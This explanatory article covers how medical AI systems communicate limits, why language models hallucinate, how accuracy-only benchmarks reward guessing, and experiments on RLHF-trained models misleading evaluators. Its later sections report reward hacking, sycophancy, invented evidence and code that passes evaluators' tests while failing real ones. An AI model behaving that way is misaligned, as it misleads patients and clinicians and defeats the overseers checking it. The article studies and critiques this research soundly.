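# Honest communication of what medical AI systems can and cannot do, and the risk of training them to sound convincing

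## What does honesty about capabilities and limits mean for a medical AI system?

Many medical AI systems are now built on language models, programs that learn to predict text and produce answers word by word. Patients ask them about symptoms and test results, and clinicians use them to look up treatments and draft notes. Wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones, so the writing gives readers little help in telling them apart. Honest communication means accurately telling the people who rely on a system what it can do, where it fails and how far to trust each answer. That depends partly on how each answer is worded and partly on the companies and hospitals that offer the system. Training methods that make answers pleasant to read may also make them sound more certain than the evidence allows.

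### How developers build a language model

Developers first train the model to predict text. They collect a very large body of text, split it into words and fragments of words, and feed the model passages with the continuation hidden. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually followed more probable next time. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, style and many medical facts, since all of these help it predict medical text. But the penalty measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a correct sentence from a textbook and a mistaken one from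 a forum count equally unless developers have filtered the forum out.

At this point the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by shaping how it responds to users. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers, then use a reward, a score for a whole answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates two or more answers to the same question and people choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In its common form, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a difference of one point means about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score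 higher. Other rewards come from comparing the answer with a known correct one, or from grading it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international scientific assessment of that name, efforts to improve capabilities increasingly concentrate on post-training. This stage also shapes how a model communicates. If graders prefer firm recommendations to hedged ones, the model will give firm recommendations more often, whether or not the evidence behind them has improved.

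Companies then add instructions, a search of the medical literature or access to a patient's record. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently, which is one reason a hospital can learn only a limited amount about the product it is buying from a test of the model alone.

### Who uses these systems

Consumer chatbots are the most familiar medical AI systems. Some are general, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also launched chatbots specifically for health, which Healthcare Dive notes typically let users connect their medical records. Clinicians have reference assistants, which answer clinical questions from the published literature, and drafting tools, which write visit notes, discharge instructions and replies to patients for a clinician to review.

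The most useful figures on the American public come from KFF, a health policy research organisation. Between 7 and 31 May 2026, KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults and asked how often, if at all, they use AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice". Twenty-nine per cent said they did so at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. The full table of answers shows that most of the growth was among people who ask now and then. Daily use rose only from 6% to 7%, while "occasionally" rose from 19% to 31% and "never" fell from 63% to 41%. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

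Estimates of how many people use AI for health advice vary with the question asked. In an earlier poll, from 24 February to 2 March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had turned to AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. West Health (2026), working with Gallup in late 2025, asked about the past 30 days and found a rate of one in four. An October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported by PBS, found that about two in ten respondents got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. In the earlier KFF poll, 16% of all adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor.

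The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026, asked physicians which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% named at least one, 9% were unsure what their practice offered, and 19% reported none. The association's press release for the survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says 81% "use AI in their practices", but that total includes the unsure. The fair figure to compare with 2023's 38% is 72%, though the comparison is still loose because the list of uses has since grown and the answers are self-reports.

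Thirty-nine per cent of the physicians use AI to summarize research and standards of care, which is the most common use and three times the share in 2024. Nineteen per cent use it to draft replies to patients' portal messages, and 17% to assist diagnosis.

A *JAMA* study examined usage records from OpenEvidence, a reference assistant for clinicians. The assistant's monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 52% of physicians' queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that the company supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors. The study counts use on one platform and does not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to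 patients.

### Four things to be honest about

"Honest about its limits" can refer to four separate matters, and a tool can do well on one while failing on the others.

Honesty about a medical AI system's limits includes telling users how reliable a particular answer is, not just how accurate the system is on average. A tool that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only half the time about interactions between rare drugs, and someone asking about a rare drug needs the lower figure. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, who tested models with colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that when a patient was unlike those in a model's training data, the model would produce a fluent recommendation with the same numeric confidence score as for a textbook case. He offers this as an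 observation, without figures.

Honesty includes telling the user what information about the patient is missing. A model has only what someone typed or what the connected record contains, and it may fill gaps with guesses. Age, pregnancy, kidney function and current medicines can each reverse the advice. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) classes a plausible finding about a patient as an unsupported claim if nothing in the case documents it. It accepts an inference beyond the stated facts if the inference is clinically defensible and the response qualifies it properly.

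Statements about these two matters are answer-level disclosure because they concern one reply to one person. Statements about the other two are system-level disclosure, which the developer or provider makes about the tool as a whole.

Honesty about a medical AI system includes stating which tasks, patients and model versions were tested. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues ran 21 models through 29 written cases. He told Managed Healthcare Executive that the models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open. If a company advertised only the final-diagnosis score, its claim would be true but would mislead a clinician who wanted help early in a work-up, when the list matters most. Physicians care about this kind of disclosure. In an American Medical Association survey, 88% of respondents rated validation of safety and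 efficacy by a trusted entity as important to adopting a tool.

Honesty includes telling readers when they are dealing with AI. People who open a chatbot already know this, but patients may not know that software drafted a portal message sent under their physician's name. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last. The ranking doesn't show what patients would want to know.

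### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches that share, and researchers have formal measures for it. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about medicines, labels each answer "99% certain", and gets 90 right. A reader who trusted that figure would expect one error instead of ten. A second system that labels each answer "60% certain" and gets 60 right is less accurate but better calibrated, so its readers know they must check its answers.

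A system can be well calibrated on average without showing which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it reports 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the reader can't tell which 40 are wrong. A clinician with ten minutes to check answers gains much more from a system that is less confident in the ones it gets wrong.

Honesty requires more than accuracy or calibration. A provider can quote an accurate test result but omit the patients on whom the tool did badly, and users can mistake a perfectly calibrated chatbot for a nurse. In people, honesty also involves intent, since a liar asserts what he does not believe, but it is unclear how to apply that idea to a language model. Medical users can largely set that question aside and ask whether the text and the provider's disclosures together give the reader a true picture. People can still judge the developer's intentions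 by ordinary moral standards.

One practical reason to use this outward test is that a model's explanation of its confidence is itself output and may not describe how the model reached its answer. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues restrict their rubric to the reasoning visible in a response. They cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would alter their own outputs. Jiang and colleagues' rubric scores factual accuracy, the handling of uncertainty and communication separately, each from 1 to 5, so that a fluent answer cannot make up for a false one. The rubric is still a proposal, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would reach the same scores.

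### An example: the feverish infant

Suppose a parent tells a medical AI system late in the evening that their baby has a temperature of 38.4 °C and asks what to do, but doesn't mention that the baby is seven weeks old. The age matters because doctors generally want to assess without delay any baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more. At that age, a serious bacterial infection may cause few other signs.

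One possible reply is confident and wrong. It attributes the fever to a mild virus, recommends fluids and rest, and suggests checking the temperature again in the morning. The parent now believes that the illness is minor and the question settled, and has no reason to mention the baby's age. If every parent who typed the same words got this reply, it would often do no harm, because many of their babies would be older and have ordinary viral infections. A system can therefore have good average results even if it gives this parent the wrong answer.

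A second reply is correct and carries a generic warning. It explains that most fevers in babies come from viruses, that fever in very young infants can signal serious illness, and that the parent should consult a doctor. But the parent cannot tell whether seven weeks counts as "very young", or whether to consult the doctor tonight or on Monday. A parent who has seen the same closing line under answers about nappy rash will probably read it as a formality. The parent may also not have a doctor within reach. KFF found that 19% of people who had used AI for health advice gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment.

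The third reply states what is unknown, what would settle it, and how the advice depends on the baby's age. Under three months, a reading of 38 °C or more means getting medical help now, even if the baby seems well. For an older baby, the next step depends on feeding, alertness and breathing. Trouble breathing or difficulty waking calls for emergency care at any age. The parent now believes something true and can act on it without waiting for another reply. A reply that listed ten unknowns and no actions would be just as candid, but it could delay the family by an hour.

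Models do not reliably behave like this unprompted. Lange and colleagues built a framework called BODHI to make them seek context and hedge. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another model's rate from zero to about 74%. The gains are large, but the framework's own designers measured them, using written cases. Lange describes BODHI as a research framework that still needs testing in real clinical work.

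### Why clinicians and patients need different things

A paediatrician who received the confident wrong reply would probably notice the missing age, but the parent could not. Useful disclosure therefore depends largely on the reader's background knowledge. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults said they were not too confident or not at all confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools. Confidence was higher among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who used it occasionally or never (51%). The poll measured how people rate their own judgement, so the gap may reflect greater skill or only greater familiarity.

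Clinicians' advantage in checking answers is limited. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries on OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries fell outside anaesthesiology. Physicians look up what they do not already know, and those are the answers they are least equipped to check from memory. Sources they can open and a list of the diagnoses that are still possible help them more than a reminder to use clinical judgement.

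The two groups also differ in how much time they have. A clinician may read dozens of drafts and summaries in a shift, and Lange argues that disagreeing with a fluent recommendation takes considerable mental effort under that pressure. Clinicians would soon stop noticing warnings if every item had them, so they need warnings concentrated on the few items that deserve a second look. A parent at home has one question and can read a longer answer, as long as it makes clear what to do and how soon.

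Clinicians are also responsible for the decision, professionally and often legally, so they need to know what a tool was tested on and when the underlying model changed. In the American Medical Association survey, 31% of physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust. Patients bear the physical consequences, and many decide alone whether to seek care at all. Of those who used AI for physical health advice, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor. Even then, the doctor may never hear about the chatbot. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients had told them so.

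## Why do language models give fluent health answers that are wrong?

A model trained to predict text learns grammar and medical phrasing far more reliably than individual medical facts. Grammar recurs in every passage of the training text, while the dose adjustment for a rarely used drug may appear in only one case report. A model can therefore state a dose in fluent clinical prose without a good basis for the number. If the dose is wrong, researchers call the statement a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

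The most developed explanation comes from three researchers who worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. Their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), traces the problem to the statistics of text prediction and to tests that reward guessing. Their 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revises the argument and adds an experiment on four models.

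### Why error-free text still produces errors

A model can repeat mistakes in its training text, which also has gaps. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), a press release on an audit of chatbots, notes that the scientific text in training data typically comes only from freely available articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies. Kalai and colleagues prove that learning to predict text would lead a model to make false statements even if every statement in its training text were true.

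The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on a task of sorting true statements from false ones. Half the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can do this sorting because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues classify a statement as valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and as an error otherwise.

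A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods. If a falsehood lands on the valid side, the model has given it a sizeable probability and will produce it correspondingly often. If a truth lands on the error side, the model has given it too little probability, and in a calibrated model much of the shortfall goes to falsehoods. This puts a floor under the rate at which the model writes something false:

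error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible falsehoods) − δ

The factor of 2 arises because each kind of statement makes up half the pile. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks as valid and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after training on text prediction, since a model with a large gap could reduce its training penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down.

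A model can easily tell correct spellings from mistakes, so its minimum error rate on spelling is close to zero. Birthdays are much harder because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern links a name to a date. If a person's birthday wasn't in its training data, the model cannot tell the true date from the false ones.

Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. If a pharmacist logs 1,000 prescriptions and 200 of them are for drugs that appear in the log only once, the method puts the chance that the next prescription will be for a drug not yet in the log at about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays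 wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of this theorem, which did not include users' questions or the option of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship.

The birthday theorem only partly carries over to medicine. It treats the right answer as random, whereas a dose often follows from the drug's class, the patient's weight and how well the kidneys work, and a model can learn those patterns. The theorem also needs many plausible wrong answers, because its lower bound on the error rate drops by 2 divided by their number. That is about half a percentage point for birthdays, but 22 points for a drug with nine plausible wrong doses. If 20% of such doses appeared only once in the training data, the lower bound would be zero, although the model could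 still make errors. Models probably still make fewer mistakes about often-repeated medical facts, such as the usual adult dose of a common drug, which appears in thousands of documents, than about less common ones, such as a rare interaction.

The 2023 theorem has a related weakness. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, points out that one form of the theorem's lower bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala need an additional assumption to remove this dependence on corpus size.

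Rare facts don't explain every hallucination. Chatbots have often invented references to papers, even though most titles appear many times in web pages, CVs and other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is the better strategy, however slim the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors earns 5 or 6.

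On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives similar error rates of 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both sets of figures are self-reported and concern general knowledge, so neither provides an error rate for health answers.

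The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The preprint prints 2, but its own formula and the *Nature* article give 3.)

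A doctor asks a model for the dose of an unfamiliar drug in a patient with kidney failure, and the model is 60% sure of its answer. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under accuracy-only scoring, wrong answers lose nothing, and the expected score is +0.6. Even if the model were only 5% sure, answering would still score +0.05 on average, compared with −2.8 under the penalty.

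### Stating the penalty in advance

Examiners have long taken marks off for wrong answers, and researchers have done the same when testing models, but usually without stating the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which include the scoring in the instructions. For example, a wrong answer might lose 3 points or, equivalently, abstaining might earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

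The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong guess at an acronym is usually harmless, while a wrong dose can injure someone. If the question states the penalty for a wrong answer, a tester can run the same model at several thresholds and check whether it abstains more often as they rise. Kalai and colleagues want developers to rewrite the main benchmarks this way, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the prominent leaderboards still reward guessing.

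A February 2026 test ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but, judging from the published scores, also cut its wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, so a developer watching a leaderboard would have reason to leave the safeguard out. When the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

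The safeguard also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but at that setting Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain came from a different procedure.

Stating the penalty alone didn't make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know." If the same holds for questions about medicines, a hospital could not make a chatbot safe just by adding a line to its instructions about how serious mistakes are.

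The experiment shows which scoring system would favour a safeguard that already exists. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model on open rubrics, so they have not shown that better leaderboards would produce more reliable models. Other researchers have tested this more directly by training models with rewards for calibrated confidence.

### What search and post-training change

The theorem about rare facts covers only models trained solely to predict text, which are not the models patients and clinicians use. Kalai and colleagues accept this, noting that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions, and that a well-trained assistant should no longer meet the calibration condition behind their proof. OpenAI's summary says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore too strong as a description of finished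 products.

Search further weakens the argument about rare facts. If a reference assistant retrieves a drug's official label, the model can read the dose there, even if it rarely appeared in training. The preprint cites several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. But a search can miss the right document, and accuracy-only scoring still rewards guessing when that happens. Search also doesn't necessarily prevent miscalculation, though better reasoning can help. The preprint mentions that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correctly count the letters in a word where other models fail.

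The claim about incentives is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues establish that popular benchmarks reward guessing, and they argue plausibly that developers choose data, methods and models with those scores in mind. They do not measure how much of the remaining error results from this. Developers also train models on human approval, which may separately encourage confident answers. Blaming tests used across the whole field is also convenient for OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked. However, the scoring argument is simple arithmetic and does not depend on who made it.

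For medicine, the scoring rule's biggest gap is that it includes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The parent of the feverish seven-week-old needed a reply that asked for the baby's age or explained why it mattered. The preprint's definition of an error excludes mistakes that depend on information missing from the question, and a tenfold overdose counts the same as a trivial mistake. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

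### How often health answers are wrong

There is no single error rate for health answers, because researchers test different questions and models and count different things as wrong. In 2026, the figure news outlets repeated most was that half of chatbots' health answers are problematic. It comes from an audit in *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026).

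Those ratings covered completeness as well as accuracy, so "problematic" doesn't always mean false. The models were also old. PsyPost lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The questions resembled common health queries, but according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, Tiller's team also wrote them to push the models towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it probably overstates how often a neutral question gets a bad answer.

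Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the chatbots in an audit did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. This may be because models do better on topics where reliable text is plentiful, although the audit did not test the cause. Open-ended questions drew significantly more highly problematic answers than closed ones. The chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, but the median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate and complete list.

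The study by Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, published in *JAMA Network Open*, tested clinical reasoning instead. It ran from January to December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, and tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a clinical reference work. They presented each case in stages, from the patient's history and test results through to treatment, and asked questions along the way. They ran every case three times, and medical students graded the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

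The results depend heavily on the grading. With partial credit, overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90% across the models, according to the physician's newsletter Peter Attia MD. Accuracy on differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, was about 75%. The researchers also calculated a failure rate, which 2 Minute Medicine defines as the proportion of questions "not answered fully correctly". By that measure, every model failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions. A list with four of five expected conditions would count as a failure, so a failed list could still be useful, though the missing condition may be the dangerous one.

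Strict grading also makes the models' success at final diagnosis less certain. Mass General Brigham announced that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. Peter Attia MD reports only that strict failure rates for final diagnosis stayed below 40%, so a model could have failed in nearly four out of ten cases.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers concluded that models settle on one answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The study did not compare the models with clinicians, however. Scoring models only on accuracy would encourage them to commit to one answer, but the study did not examine how they acquired the habit. The models had no access to search, guidelines or patient records, and could probably do better with them. On the other hand, the MSD Manual is public,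 so some models may have encountered the cases in training.

Tests of newer models suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the task. For patients' questions about a wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors in 11 answers each, and none of the 44 answers met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. But 11 answers without an error are weak evidence of reliability, because a chatbot that got a fifth of such questions wrong would still have about a 9% chance of answering 11 correctly.

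*Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* compared chatbots' and pharmacists' intravenous feeding plans for critically ill adults. Every chatbot plan had at least one significant safety issue, and nearly 25% had a critical one. The chatbots generally handled energy and protein better than electrolytes and micronutrients, so a plan can look competent overall but be unsafe in its details.

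Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which limits fabrication but leaves readers with less to check.

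These rates don't show whether a chatbot is worse than the help a person would otherwise get. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study of written cases from Kenya, models including o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored clinicians on most measures of quality, with some of the largest gaps in safety. The clinicians often left out critical information. The models' answers were much longer, which left more room for the points graders were looking for.

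## Does training on human approval teach models to persuade rather than to be correct?

Training on human approval can teach a model to persuade, mainly when the people or programs grading its answers cannot check them well. In the most direct experiment, people accepted more wrong answers from models trained this way, but critics later showed that the models in its reading task had rarely received enough text to answer correctly. A commercial case is harder to dismiss. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then withdrew it within days for sycophancy (agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy).

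### Correctness, approval and the training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that a developer might reward. The developer wants to reward correctness, but establishing it can take several experts working without a time limit. The developer can instead collect human approval, usually from one person with a few minutes per answer. Even that is too slow for training, which needs a score for every answer the model tries out. Developers therefore use scores from a reward model that imitates human approval.

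These measures mostly agree on easy questions but differ when answers are hard to check. Suppose a rater compares two replies about an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease. One gives a dose and a tidy reason, while the other includes a request for a blood test result and an explanation that the dose depends on it. A rater who has two minutes and doesn't know the drug may well prefer the reply with the dose, whether or not it is right. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices can learn to score a firm dose with a tidy reason highly, but not which doses are right, because the raters' choices don't contain that information.

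Some arithmetic shows how much a model can gain this way. Let c be the share of its answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

If half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, overall approval is 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, approval rises to 72.5%, although the model is no more accurate. To reach the same approval through knowledge alone, the model would have to be right 81% of the time, which is harder for a model that lacks the facts than improving its wording.

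Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Developers can often spot it. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model whose summaries scored high on an automatic measure but were barely readable. Reward hacking is more dangerous when the behaviour that raises the score also convinces people, because developers checking the model will then believe it has improved.

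### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues used two non-medical tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

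Wen and colleagues used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming. They trained both first on examples of good answers and then with a reward. For reading, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

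For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between people.

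Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Each group saw answers to 250 questions from before and after the reward training, without knowing which version had written them. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

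Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

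The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. With the reward model from the same task, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators made more errors on the later versions even though they checked them at least as carefully. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

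In their wrong answers, both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsense, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The later version invented plausible statistics, chose passages that seemed to support its answer, and argued consistently. In one programming example, the later version's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's. The later code was also harder to follow, which left the evaluator more dependent on the few tests they had written.

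As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward based on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy then improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often chose "not sure". Doubt is better than acceptance when an answer is wrong, but weak explanations would also make a right answer harder to trust. The comparison suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made errors more persuasive.

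Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading answers with a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment, although a similar detector had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reading model usually lacked the evidence it needed. The training program cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not contain enough information to settle the questions.

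The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded good. When the critics ran the original code, the reading model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story.

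Accuracy now rose with the reward. The critics give the increase as 49% to 72% in one place and 36% to 70% in another. Either way, the model went from doing no better than guessing to answering most questions correctly.

Because they had changed several things at once, the critics also tried the new model and instructions with the old, shortened stories and a reward model that still could not see the text. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text was a large obstacle to learning the right answers. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose as accuracy fell, did not return. That pattern therefore also depended on the older model or the older instructions, so it is an unreliable basis for predictions about other systems.

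The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The training program cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues ran some small checks on this task but did not rerun it. They also did not rerun the reading experiment with the other reward model or ask people to judge any of their repaired model's answers.

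### How much of the finding survives

In a response that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original researchers said the weak rewards were part of the design, meant to imitate people who cannot check a long article in the time they have. They said they had never instructed the models to deceive or rewarded deception as such. They added that widely used training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents. They still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

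The reply is persuasive about intentions but less so about realism. The human evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes, but the reward model that stood in for them was not given it. According to the critics, the paper never mentions this difference or the shortened stories. The earlier studies that the reply cites as precedents gave judges some help, such as a debate between two models or a tool for checking quotations.

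The human results still hold for the models that people judged. Evaluators with a time limit and a bonus for accuracy accepted many more wrong answers from the models after the training. The reading experiment shows what can happen when rewards are assigned without access to the truth, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The percentages probably overestimate the effect in a well-built system.

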